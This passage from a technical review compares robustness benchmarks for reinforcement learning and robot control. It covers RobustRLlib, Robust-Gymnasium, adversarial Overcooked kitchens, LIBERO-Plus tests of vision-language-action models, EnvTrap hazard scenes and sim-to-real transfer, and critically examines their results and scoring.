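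The main experiment used five of the tasks, excluding the pole task, and varied three parameters in each. All methods used the same standard algorithm, TD3, as their base and trained for five million steps with ten seeds.

| Task | Average: TD3 | Average: randomization | Average: M2TD3 | Worst: TD3 | Worst: randomization | Worst: M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,600 | 7,501 | 5,577 | −124 | 20 | 2,323 |
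| HalfCheetah | 2,351 | 6,170 | 4,001 | −546 | 2,211 | 2,032 |
| Hopper | 733 | 1,688 | 1,193 | 69 | 245 | 274 |
| Walker | 2,965 | 4,611 | 4,311 | 114 | 1,318 | 2,214 |
| Humanoid | 100,533 | 110,940 | 109,598 | 64,577 | 64,887 | 71,901 |

Domain randomization had the highest average score on all five tasks, and M2TD3, which trains against the worst parameters it can find, had the highest worst-case score on four. The ranking reverses most clearly on Ant, where domain randomization scored about a third higher than M2TD3 on average but almost nothing in the worst environment. That environment may be extreme, since the parameter range allows one front leg to weigh 75 times its nominal mass.

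Several of the other differences mean little. On the humanoid task, M2TD3's worst-case lead over TD3 is about 7,300, but its standard deviation across seeds is 24,300. On Hopper, M2TD3 has the best worst-case return, but it is only 274 on a task where the robot can earn more than 3,000. Readers can't see this in Zouitine and colleagues' main tables, which rescale the returns so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 on every task.

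RARL's worst-case performance was better than TD3's on all five tasks, but its average performance was worse on three. Another method trains against an opponent that shares control of the robot's actions, and its worst-case performance was below TD3's on every task. Its protection against disturbed actions evidently did not extend to changes in mass and friction.

Domain randomization and M2TD3 trained agents on the same parameter ranges as the test, while TD3 trained only at the nominal values. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method prepares an agent for a known range, but not how the agent performs when an engineer guesses the range wrong.

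### Robust-Gymnasium: more kinds of disturbance

Robust-Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, covers a much wider range of disturbances and more than sixty tasks, including car racing, kitchen work, dexterous hands, humanoids and robots controlled by several agents. The user chooses whether to disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment, and how often. The disturbance can be random noise, an adversary, a change in the robot's body or outside interference. In one door-opening task, a second robot arm gets in the way.

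The benchmark has two test procedures. In the *post-training* procedure, the disturbance starts only after training has ended. In the *in-training* procedure, it is present during both training and testing. When random noise was added to HalfCheetah's observations or actions, PPO's return fell quickly as the noise grew, particularly when PPO had trained without noise.

Gu and colleagues tested the robust methods with the in-training procedure. OMPO, a method for changing dynamics, performed much worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant. The formula for this test varies gravity between normal and about twice normal. RSC, which tries to stop a policy from relying on misleading correlations, learned more steadily than two other robust methods in a test where the distance to a door and the height of its handle changed together. These results show how well the methods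 learn under disturbance, but not how their policies would handle a disturbance absent from training. Gu and colleagues used only three to five seeds, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### RobustRLlib: twenty methods on one grid

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. Its library contains 23 algorithms: six standard ones, fifteen robust ones, and two that combine robustness with a limit on a safety cost. Some, such as RARL and domain randomization, learn online by interacting with a simulator. So does ATLA, which trains against a learned attacker that perturbs the agent's observations. Others, such as RFQI and RAMBO, learn offline from recorded data.

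The tests use 273 perturbation configurations, each a particular change at a particular strength. Of these, 220 form the main grid, 44 compare types of perturbation, and 9 test combined perturbations. Chen and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and ran every resulting policy for 20 episodes per configuration. To compare tasks, they rescaled returns so that a random policy typically scores 0 and an expert or another reference scores 100. On Hopper, for example, a return of 1,607 scores 50.

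The main grid compares fourteen robust methods with the six standard ones on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. It changes one factor at a time, at four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the factors are gravity, body shape and motor strength, and the levels range from 10 to 40 per cent above or below nominal.

Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew, and the robust methods' lead over the standard ones narrowed from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. Robust training may still matter just as much under severe changes, because a smaller lead in points can be a larger relative advantage. If the standard methods had fallen from 60 to 15, for example, the robust methods' relative advantage would have grown from 17 to 34 per cent. The scores are averages, so they don't show which method performs best in its worst case.

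The groups differ in more than robustness. Six of the fourteen robust methods learn online, compared with two of the six standard ones, and the online and offline methods face partly different tasks. Robust methods may also build on a better standard algorithm, called the base learner. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each robust method with its own base learner, where they had one:

| Type of robust method | Gain over all standard methods | Gain over own base learner | Methods in the second comparison |
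|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Online, changed training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Offline, changed data | 7.6 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 | 3 |

The second comparison is the better test of whether robust training helps. The offline methods that generate possible futures had the largest gain over the standard group, but only a 2.5-point gain over their base learner, with a 95 per cent interval that includes zero. Both online types had clear gains over their base learners. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed data may not cover the tested changes well enough for offline methods to learn much about those changes.

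Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of robust training. ATLA and its variant ATLA-SA trained for about five million steps, while PPO, their base learner, trained for two million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference so that their results would be comparable with the original ATLA experiments, but any gain over PPO could partly reflect the longer training. ATLA-SA also has a memory of 100 steps, which could help it detect a lasting change in the dynamics regardless of its adversarial training.

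Most methods were trained without the perturbations used in testing. Domain randomization is a partial exception, because on the walking robots it varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10 per cent during training. The mildest tests changed these three factors by exactly 10 per cent, the edge of the training range. The more severe tests went beyond that range but varied the same factors.

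### The shift a method targets and the shift it withstands

Chen and colleagues used 44 of the configurations to compare types of perturbation on Hopper, including sensor noise and attacks, disturbed actions, weaker motors, pushes and delays. Domain randomization built on the standard algorithm SAC did best under changed dynamics, which it targets, and also under delays. ATLA-SA did best under false observations, which it targets, and also under disturbed actions. The best offline method varied with the type of perturbation.

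They conclude that a method's target does not reliably predict its strengths. This is less clear for the online methods, since those that did best under false observations and under changed dynamics had each been trained for that problem. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a method may also help with problems it wasn't designed for and that others with the same target may do worse. The 44 configurations consist of 22 settings on a single robot, each used once for online methods and once for offline ones. The methods might rank differently on a robot that can't fall over.

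Combined perturbations reduced performance much more. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and an offline method called RORL on Hopper and on Pusher, an arm that pushes an object to a goal. For Hopper, they changed friction, mass and motor strength, added noise to the motor commands, pushed the torso and delayed each command by 8 to 16 milliseconds. For Pusher, they changed the dynamics, added sensor noise, varied the control timing and moved the goal by 25 centimetres.

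Both methods lost more than half of their nominal scores under the combined changes, which did more harm than any single type. Changed dynamics were the most harmful single type on both tasks. Delay was second on Hopper, where it lowered the score by about two thirds, and the moved goal was second on Pusher, where it lowered the score by about a quarter. A late command can make a hopping robot fall, while an arm pushing an object has more time to correct its motion.

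These losses don't show that every robust method fails under combined changes, because the combined test left out domain randomization, which did best under changed dynamics and delay in the separate tests. Chen and colleagues chose ATLA-SA and RORL as the strongest online and offline methods, but both target false observations. The Pusher ranges are also extreme, with the heaviest arm links weighing about a thousand times as much as the lightest. Failure somewhere in that range is weak evidence that a method would fail on an arm whose mass is known to within 20 per cent.

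### Humanoid, drawer and vision-language-action tests

Chen and colleagues also tested five methods on two more realistic simulated robots, the Unitree G1 humanoid and a Franka arm that opens a drawer. They built all five on PPO, gave them the same amount of training within each task and used three random seeds. Two of the methods, RAMU and SPiDR, are also designed to keep a safety cost within a set limit.

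For the humanoid, the researchers measured return under five changes outside the training ranges, such as a very slippery floor and links 1.5 times as heavy. They also ran a separate test that delayed its commands by 20 to 80 milliseconds and counted how often it stayed upright for 20 seconds. The two policies with the highest returns stayed upright in only about a quarter of the delayed runs. SPiDR had the best survival rate.

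For the arm, success meant opening the drawer by more than 30 centimetres. The safety cost measured the arm's use of its joint limits, with a budget of 20 per episode. The fourteen test conditions changed friction, cabinet mass, drawer damping, arm control settings or delay beyond the training ranges.

| Policy | Opened the drawer | Stayed within the joint-limit budget |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 99.6% | 0% |
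| SPiDR | 99.6% | 84% |

The policy trained with domain randomization almost always opened the drawer but never kept within the joint-limit budget. On task success alone, the two policies would have looked equally good. However, domain randomization had no training objective that limited joint-limit cost, so the overrun is not surprising. The results also cover only perturbed conditions, so they don't show whether the policy would have exceeded the budget without perturbations.

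Domain randomization, ATLA and SPiDR had an advantage in these tests because they trained with varied conditions, while plain PPO and RAMU trained only in the nominal environment. The drawer tests used values outside the training ranges but mostly varied the same factors. For example, the cabinet's mass ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal in training and was set to 0.6 or 1.4 in the tests. Such tests show whether a policy can handle more extreme values of a factor that was varied in training, but not whether it can handle a new kind of fault.

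The last test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Chen and colleagues trained it further on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then tested it in a simulator under eight kinds of change. It kept 95 per cent of its nominal score under the largest change in gravity and 33 per cent under the strongest blur. A brightness change altered the images about seven times as much as that blur but had almost no effect on the score, so the size of an image change is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance.

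Blur is not a physical perturbation, however, and the score measures how closely the arms follow a recorded demonstration. The arms could insert the battery by a different path and score badly, or follow the demonstration closely and still miss the slot. This test compared perturbations on one model, so it doesn't show whether any robust training method would help.

### Standard, robust and classical controllers

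Classical controllers are a natural baseline because engineers already use them for many of these tasks. The benchmark *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) runs classical and learned controllers on the same simulated cart-pole and quadrotors. It can add noise, sudden steps or brief impulses to commands and sensor readings, apply outside forces, and change masses and lengths. One of its classical controllers, the linear quadratic regulator, uses simplified equations of motion to calculate commands that minimise a penalty on distance from the target and control effort. The benchmark can use the same penalty, with the sign reversed, as the reward for reinforcement learning.

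For a simple machine, an engineer can calculate how much change a classical controller tolerates. The more responsive policy for the two-wheeled balancing robot is in effect such a controller. It multiplies the lean by 1.2 − g at each step, so the robot recovers whenever the motor strength g is between 0.2 and 2.2. This calculation assumes that the equation for the lean is correct, but a real robot may slip or reach the limit of its motors. For a neural network, engineers usually have to find the limits by testing it at many motor strengths.

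*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) used this benchmark to compare cart-pole controllers trained with the standard algorithms PPO and SAC with those trained with RARL and RAP, a version of RARL with several opponents. The disturbances were random noise, steps, impulses and two kinds of repeating wave, applied to the commands, the observations or the top of the pole.

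The robust methods did no better overall than the standard ones. PPO often did best, and it balanced the pole almost perfectly even with a constant error of up to 5 newtons in its commands. Brief false readings had little effect on any controller, but repeating waves added to the observations made all of them fail.

Adding random noise during training rarely helped either. Policies trained without noise usually did best even in noisy tests, and longer training did not change this. This result need not conflict with the gains from domain randomization, because random noise changes at every step and gives the policy no lasting condition to detect, unlike a mass drawn once per episode. The cart-pole is also simple enough that ordinary training may already produce a tolerant policy.

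Glossop and colleagues' scoring rule has a serious fault, because it can favor controllers that fail early. They add up the rewards in an episode and divide by the number of steps before it ends. A controller that earns 0.9 per step for 10 steps and then drops the pole scores 0.9, while one that wobbles but keeps the pole up for all 250 steps at 0.7 per step scores 0.7. Dividing by 250 in both cases would give 0.036 and 0.7. Glossop noticed the problem in an earlier account of the tests, *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (2022), where SAC sometimes scored higher because it failed sooner.

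Some close rankings also differ between the two accounts. With random noise in the commands, RARL scored highest in the earlier account and RAP in the later one, which suggests that small differences between the methods are not reliable. The main comparison did not include a classical controller. Glossop lists as future work a comparison with model predictive control, a classical method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. These experiments therefore show that standard reinforcement learning can match robust training on a simple task, but not whether either is more robust than classical control.

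### What the grids leave out

Coarse grids can miss narrow failures. RobustRLlib's main grid tests each walking robot at eight non-nominal values of gravity, spaced 0.1 times nominal apart except for the gap around the nominal value. A robot that falls only when gravity is between 1.23 and 1.27 times nominal would pass every test. The grid also changes one factor at a time, so it misses failures that occur only when factors combine, such as a robot that can handle weak motors or high gravity but not both. Testing every combination, as RRLS does, quickly requires a large number of environments. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 environments and seven give ten million.

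Random draws take less compute but can miss rare combinations. RobustRLlib's combined tests use 20 episodes per policy, with the same evaluation seed for all policies. If the shared seed gives every policy the same 20 sets of conditions, there is about a 36 per cent chance that no policy is tested on a harmful combination that occurs in 5 per cent of draws.

The severity levels in RobustRLlib also differ between tasks. For the walking robots, a higher level means a larger change in the same factor, but for an arm reaching toward a target, the first three levels reduce motor strength to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 times nominal, and the most severe level doubles it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks on robots in mazes have no natural order of severity. The narrowing from 10.3 to 5.1 points is therefore an average over several scales.

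Most tests hold physical parameters fixed within an episode. This can represent a robot carrying a heavier load, but not one whose motor overheats as it works. RobustRLlib includes a few Hopper tests in which conditions change, such as a motor that gradually loses a fifth of its strength and one whose strength rises and falls. RRLS can also test a policy against an opponent that changes the conditions at every step. The RRLS paper reports scores for each policy against the opponent it had trained with, but warns that these scores don't rank the methods, because the opponents had different powers.

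Errors in the simulator affect all these scores. If a benchmark's contact model is wrong, it will still be wrong when the benchmark doubles the friction. Chen and colleagues partly address this in the battery task by measuring a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians on the real platform. Both values are at the second of their four severity levels, so the tests cover conditions milder and harsher than those measured. The scores still come from a simulator, and two policies may rank in the opposite order on the physical arms.

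## Experiments with rearranged scenes

Scene perturbations do not change the dynamics, so a robot that looks for a cup needs no new skill when someone moves the cup. But a robot that has memorised a routine for one layout will reach for the wrong place.

### Choosing a harmful kitchen

Wang and Liu split the state into an agent part, such as a character's position, and an environmental part, the surroundings. They define a scene perturbation as a change that an attacker makes only to the environmental part, at the start, and that results in a scene *reachable* from the usual one. For example, the attacker may put an onion on a kitchen counter if a cook could have put it there, but may not put one inside a wall.

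Their test environment is Overcooked, a video game in which two characters put onions in a pot, dish out the soup and deliver it. One policy controls both characters. Wang and Liu measure the size of a change by counting objects. One unit is an onion on an empty counter, a dish on an empty counter, or any number of onions in an empty pot. The distance D between two scenes is the smallest number of units that turns one into the other. The attacker looks for

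min over ê of ρ(π, ê), subject to D(e, ê) ≤ 3,

where e is the usual starting scene, ê is the altered one, and ρ is the expected return of policy π from that start.

Playing out games in every possible altered kitchen would take too long, so the program estimates the damage from games it has recorded in the usual kitchen. At each recorded step t, it calculates a slope gₜ, which describes how the probability of the agent's preferred action varies with the environmental part of the input. It then computes

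J(ê) = Σₜ gₜ · (e − ê).

A high J means the added objects are expected to make the agent abandon its usual actions often. Each object affects the input independently, so the program can score the placements one at a time and combine the best. For example, to choose three of 40 possible placements, it computes 40 scores instead of scoring all 9,880 combinations. The program also discards placements that were common in the recorded games, since the agent has already practised with those.

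This estimate is rough. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, but an onion appears on a counter all at once. The formula also assumes that the change persists, so an onion that the agent picks up and cooks early on still counts at the end of the game. These errors do not distort the scores Wang and Liu report, because they played real games in the kitchens they selected. However, the search may have missed kitchens in which the agents would score even lower.

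### Boosted Adversarial Training

Continuing reinforcement learning in the harmful kitchens can fail as a defence, because an agent that never delivers any soup gets no reward to learn from. RARL fails for the same reason when its opponent is too strong. Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), therefore begins with a stage of supervised learning, in which the agent copies target outputs instead of learning from rewards.

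For this stage, the program takes states from 20 recorded games and adds objects to them, using five altered starts from the attack and five random ones. It trains a copy of the policy to act in these states roughly as the original did without the objects. An exact match might teach the agent to ignore its surroundings, so the program softens the target probabilities. For example, probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent for two actions become about 81 and 19 per cent. The copy's estimate of a state's value can also differ from the original's by up to 5 per cent without penalty. Another part of the training objective keeps the copy close to the original in unaltered states.

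The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of the usual start and the ten altered ones. It lasts 8 million steps, compared with 10 million for the original training.

### What three objects did

Wang and Liu tested six kitchen layouts, with five independently trained agents per method and 100 games for each altered start. In the layout called Cross, an agent given extra training in the usual kitchen scored 399.5 when nothing changed. With up to three randomly added objects its score fell to 36.1, and with chosen objects it fell to 5.0. BAT raised these three scores to 459.7, 279.4 and 196.3. The averages over all six layouts show a similar pattern:

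| Training | Usual kitchen | Random objects | Chosen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training, usual kitchen only | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random objects alone, without an attacker, caused most of the damage, lowering the score of the agent with extra training by nearly nine tenths. BAT's results also show that the tasks were still possible in the altered kitchens, so most of that loss came from the policy.

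Random object placements harmed the agents more when Wang and Liu excluded placements that were common in the recorded games, and so more familiar to the agents. Placements chosen to defeat one agent also harmed other agents more than random placements did, though less than placements chosen for those agents. Before the extra training, agents that had practised with a varied pool of partners resisted the attack better than agents trained only with themselves. Wang and Liu attribute this to the wider range of states those agents had seen.

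RADIAL trains a policy to resist small errors in its observations, much as smoothness regularisation does. It gave some protection against chosen objects in five of the six layouts but reduced the score in the usual kitchen by a third on average. The comparison puts RADIAL at a disadvantage because Wang and Liu trained it against input changes of at most 1/255, a limit suited to small changes in pixel brightness, whereas adding an onion to a counter typically changes an input from 0 to 1. The result therefore shows that protection against tiny errors transfers poorly to added objects, but it does not show how well a defence trained with a much larger limit would work.

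Training from varied starts, which used the same starting scenes as BAT but no supervised stage, was a stronger baseline. Under attack, it scored higher than BAT in Coordination Ring (221.1 to 197.2) and Double Rings (153.7 to 138.0), though these leads are small relative to the standard errors of 11 to 15 points on each score. BAT's leads in two other layouts are equally uncertain, so its advantage under attack comes mainly from Cross and from Clear Div., where it scored 247.8 against 114.1. With random objects, BAT scored higher in all six layouts.

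The experiment doesn't show how much of this advantage comes from the supervised stage, because BAT also starts from an agent already trained to cook, and Wang and Liu did not test such an agent with fine-tuning on altered starts alone. BAT's better score in the usual kitchen fits the theory that an agent with a full view of the scene can learn to handle a new layout without performing worse in the old one.

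Overcooked is a two-dimensional game that gives the agent a complete description of the kitchen, so the agent never has to recognise an onion in a camera image. Because the counters start empty, the attacker can only add objects. The experiments therefore did not test the effect of a missing pan or a relocated stove. BAT also trained on the same kinds of added object that it faced in the tests.

### Groups that continue to learn

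Wang and Liu's agents stop learning before the test, but Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, studied groups that keep learning after the layout changes. They call a group C-resilient up to a distance K if it keeps at least a share C of its original reward in every altered environment within that distance. In their experiments, they used a weaker requirement based on the average share over random alterations.

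The tests used three simulated tasks. In Taxi, several taxis carry passengers around a grid, and in Harvest and Cleanup, agents gather apples from a shared supply. After 100,000 episodes, the researchers added walls, changed starting positions, moved passengers or apples, or altered rewards. They measured each change by adding up the differences in rewards and transitions between corresponding states.

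The agents in some groups can communicate. In one version, each agent broadcasts the experiences whose rewards differed most from its predictions, and the other agents learn from those experiences as if they were their own. If one taxi finds a road blocked, the others can learn about it without driving there. In other versions, the agents learn to communicate using symbols with no preset meaning.

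| Task | Share of reward kept, no communication | Share kept, with communication |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 6% | 15–27% |
| Harvest | 25% | 33–38% |
| Taxi | 27% | 34–38% |

These results are for the largest changes tested. The difference is clearest in Cleanup. In Taxi, the gap is about 10 percentage points, which is less than the standard deviation of 13 to 17 points across the eight runs. Most of the communicating groups also earned more before the change, so lower initial earnings alone do not explain why they kept a larger share.

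The study measures recovery through further learning, which matters if it is acceptable for a robot to fail for a while. It doesn't show how well the agents would have done with their policies frozen. The study combines walls, moved resources and changed rewards, so the effect of layout can't be separated from the rest.

### Moved objects and moved cameras

Larger tests of rearranged scenes use vision-language-action models, which must find objects in camera images. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated 10,030 variants of 40 simulated robot-arm tasks and tested ten models on them. The original tasks came from LIBERO and include putting a can of soup in a basket. Nine of the models had learned by *imitation*, copying recorded demonstrations, and one had additional reinforcement learning.

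Each variant changes one of seven factors. The layout of the objects and the starting pose of the arm are physical factors. Camera position, image noise, lighting and background textures affect only what the model observes here, although lighting and textures are physical features of a room. The seventh factor is the wording of the instruction.

Studies from 2026 ran newer models on the same factors. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared their model w²VLA with π0.5, a larger model with extensive training on robot data. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, tested ABot-M0, and *Leap-VLA* (2026) introduced a model designed for fast control. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, trained policies called JAM on top of different pretrained networks,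 including a video generator (Wan) and an image generator (Ovis-U1). These models also learned from demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each completed:

| Model | Arm pose | Layout | Camera | Noise | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 6 | 69 | 14 | 79 | 85 | 81 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 32 | 74 | 56 | 76 | 89 | 93 |
| π0.5 | 77 | 86 | 72 | 87 | 96 | 95 |
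| ABot-M0 | 61 | 79 | 66 | 90 | 95 | 94 |
| Leap-VLA | 68 | not given | 77 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| w²VLA | 60 | 67 | 10 | 88 | 87 | 88 |
| JAM (Wan) | 68 | 81 | 25 | 53 | 93 | 46 |
| JAM (Ovis-U1) | 49 | 72 | 84 | 92 | 96 | 80 |

Physical changes are not consistently harder or easier than observational ones. For π0, the hardest change is physical (arm pose), the second hardest is observational (camera), and the third is the other physical change. Leap-VLA has the most trouble with lighting and background, which most of the other models handle well. Of the two JAM policies, the one built on the video generator does better on both physical factors and worse on all four observational ones.

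The cues a model learned to rely on better explain its robustness. w²VLA locates the target on the grid of the camera image and learns which arm movement goes with each location. Moving the camera breaks that relation but adding noise does not, so the model completes 10 per cent of tasks with a moved camera and 88 per cent with added noise. With a moved camera, OpenVLA-OFT completes 56 per cent of tasks, but a version without the wrist camera completes only 10 per cent. The wrist camera moves with the robot's hand, so its view of a nearby object does not depend on where the main camera stands. In *TBD-VLA* (2026), pretraining on a large dataset raised success by 58 percentage points under camera changes and by 28 points under noise, perhaps because the data contained a wider range of views.

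The factors also lack a common scale. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice its usual distance away, but nobody can say what change in lighting would be equally large. RobustRLlib's test of a vision-language-action model had the same problem. Fei and colleagues also removed variants that all or most of their baseline models solved, which lowers the scores and makes them depend on the models used for filtering. The table is therefore more reliable for comparing models' profiles across factors than for ranking the factors. Even these comparisons are approximate, because Yu and colleagues tested JAM on a fixed sample of 1,506 variants.

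### Has the robot learned where the object is?

The layout scores combine results from two kinds of change that had very different effects. Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to some scenes and moved or turned the target in others. The extra objects slightly reduced the performance of five of the models they tested, including π0, but moving the target reduced it much more. The researchers conclude that these models had partly memorised the target's position.

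They found further evidence when they replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction for a scene that contained both. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to keep reaching for the soup. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, in which the scene alone was enough to identify what the robot was usually meant to do there. Such a model can appear robust to rewording because it makes little use of the instruction.

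Rearranging a scene can make a task harder even when the robot knows exactly where the object is, because a moved object may need a different reach or grasp. Tsagkas and colleagues gave w²VLA the target's outline from the simulator, to compensate for objects that did not look like their names. Its success rate still fell from 89 to 67 per cent when the layout changed.

Fei and colleagues tried to improve robustness by training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which they made by replaying recorded actions in altered scenes and keeping the successful runs. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall success rate from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent, in a version trained jointly on all the task groups. The largest gain was under camera changes, from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. The success rate rose from 68.7 to 77.6 per cent with changed layouts, and from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with changed arm poses.

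The uneven gains reflect what the new data contained. The demonstrations varied the camera but not the arm's starting pose, and they added objects without moving the target, because automatically generated demonstrations of moved targets were unreliable. The test cameras also differed from some of the training cameras by only 5 degrees in viewing angle.

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition, and consistently found less success than they would have if the effects of the two changes were independent. For example, if each change alone left a robot with 80 per cent of its original success rate, independent effects would leave it with 64 per cent when both were made. Testing one factor at a time would therefore overstate how well a robot would perform in a room where someone has moved both the camera and the furniture.

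Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark appeared. The best of Fei and colleagues' original models completed 69.6 per cent of the variants. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.5 per cent for π0.5, 86.2 per cent for its own method and 88.0 per cent for the competing ACoT-VLA. The last two had been adapted to LIBERO-Plus data, so their scores do not measure performance on unfamiliar changes.

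Progress on one physical factor need not carry over to the other. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 per cent success from changed arm poses, but says its method does not by itself solve large rearrangements or changes of viewpoint. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026), a planning system that looks up video clips of demonstrations while it works completed 95.8 per cent of a sample of 120 variants. Layout was its weakest factor at 88.2 per cent, which at this sample size means about two failures.

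### Does reinforcement learning help?

Evidence from robot arms is mixed on whether models trained by reinforcement learning cope better than models trained by imitation when a scene looks different. One might expect them to, because imitation shows a model what to do in the states that the demonstrator visited, while reinforcement learning lets it learn from its own mistakes.

The most direct comparison in LIBERO-Plus is between OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA, the same model trained further by reinforcement learning. OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.6 per cent of the variants and RIPT-VLA 68.4 per cent. Their scores were identical for layout, at 74.2 per cent, and almost identical for arm pose, at 31.9 and 31.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning on the usual tasks evidently did not make the model more robust.

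RIPT-VLA had little to learn from in those tasks, because OpenVLA-OFT already completed 97.1 per cent of them and RIPT-VLA's training method discards any starting situation in which all attempts succeed or all fail. This may explain the lack of improvement, but Fei and colleagues did not test that by running the same training in altered scenes.

*VLA-RFT* (2025) fine-tuned an imitation-trained model by reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator, then tested it with the objects, the robot's gripper, or both shifted. The tuned model did better than the original under every type of shift. It also used a broader range of actions, which could help it recover from an unfamiliar start. These tests used their own sets of shifts, so the result does not directly contradict the one for RIPT-VLA.

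Reinforcement learning can also improve the part of a system that decides what to do next. In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a planner that calls a separate vision-language-action model for individual skills, checks the result and chooses the next step. They trained it first on successful examples, then by reinforcement learning with a reward only for completing the task. They kept the vision-language-action model fixed throughout.

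On LIBERO-Plus, the planner's success rate rose from 19.2 per cent without training to 66.7 per cent after imitation and 72.2 per cent after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 7.0 percentage points under changed lighting but only 2.2 under changed layouts. After this stage, the planner solved 1,547 variants that it had failed after imitation, but failed 999 that it had solved. The overall gain is too large to be due to chance.

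Since the low-level skills did not change, this gain must have come from the planner's decisions. A planner can trigger another attempt after a missed grasp, for example, but it cannot add a grasp that the underlying model lacks. This may be why layout improved least. None of the three comparisons tests reinforcement learning against imitation in the same deliberately rearranged scenes, which would be the closest equivalent of Wang and Liu's experiment.

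### When the usual action becomes dangerous

In all these tests, a rearranged scene does harm by making the robot fail at its task. A rearranged scene can also leave the task easy but make the usual way of doing it dangerous. For example, if a robot must clear a desk by removing a box, and someone has placed a heavy object on top of the box, removing the box in the usual way makes the object fall.

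*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents 143 templates of this kind. The attacker may only rearrange objects already in the scene and cannot change the instruction, the model or the sensors. Each template has a safe scene, a trap, and a control called a null-trap. In the null-trap, the heavy object stands beside the box, so the scene looks as unusual as the trap but the usual action is safe. This control helps distinguish a failure to notice the danger from confusion over an unfamiliar arrangement.

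Four vision-language-action models and a smaller policy triggered the hazard in 83.4 per cent of trap scenes on average. Human evaluators could usually recognise the hazards from the same observations and instructions. Liu and colleagues accepted a template only if the target action caused harm in the trap and worked safely in the other two scenes. Policies that repeat their usual actions would therefore be expected to trigger the hazard often, and the models did repeat them in most cases.

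In Overcooked, added objects disrupted a routine that would still have worked, whereas in a trap scene the robot carries out its routine competently and the routine itself causes the damage. More practice at completing the task would not necessarily help, since a robot can clear the desk and still drop what was on the box. Its training must also penalise the damage or show the robot how to avoid it.

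Liu and colleagues added a separate model that predicts the consequences of each proposed action, blocks actions it classifies as hazardous and triggers replanning. In simulation, this reduced the hazard rate by an average of 76.3 percentage points, while success in safe scenes stayed above 77 per cent. The model also reduced hazards in templates held out of its training, but those came from the same seven categories of trap, so it could still miss unfamiliar kinds of hazard.

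## Experiments on real robots

Trials on real robots are slow and break things, so most researchers run only 5 to 30 per condition. They also disagree about what counts as failure. One team ends a run at the first misstep, while another counts a run as a success if the robot falls over but gets up again.

### A pushing arm and a cube-turning hand

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, then ran it on a real arm without further training. They drew new values for 95 parameters in each simulated episode. The masses of the arm's links, for example, ranged from a quarter to four times their default values. They also varied the time between commands, as a simple model of delay, and added noise to every observation. They made little effort to match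 the simulator to the real arm, and the two moved quite differently given the same commands.

A trial succeeded if the puck ended within 7 centimetres of the target. These counts follow from the published success rates:

| Training | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Everything varied, network with memory | 25 of 28 |
| Everything varied, network without memory | 8 of 12 |
| Nothing varied, network without memory | 0 of 10 |
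| With memory, link masses fixed | 14 of 22 |
| With memory, puck friction fixed | 13 of 27 |
| With memory, time between commands fixed | 5 of 17 |
| With memory, no observation noise | 3 of 12 |

Without any variation in training, the policy never succeeded on the real arm. Leaving out delay or noise reduced success the most, although the samples are too small to rank those two. Peng and colleagues then taped a packet of crisps under the puck, which lowered its friction and changed how it slid, but success stayed at 91 per cent. Training had varied the puck's friction fiftyfold, so this real physical perturbation may have been similar to conditions in training.

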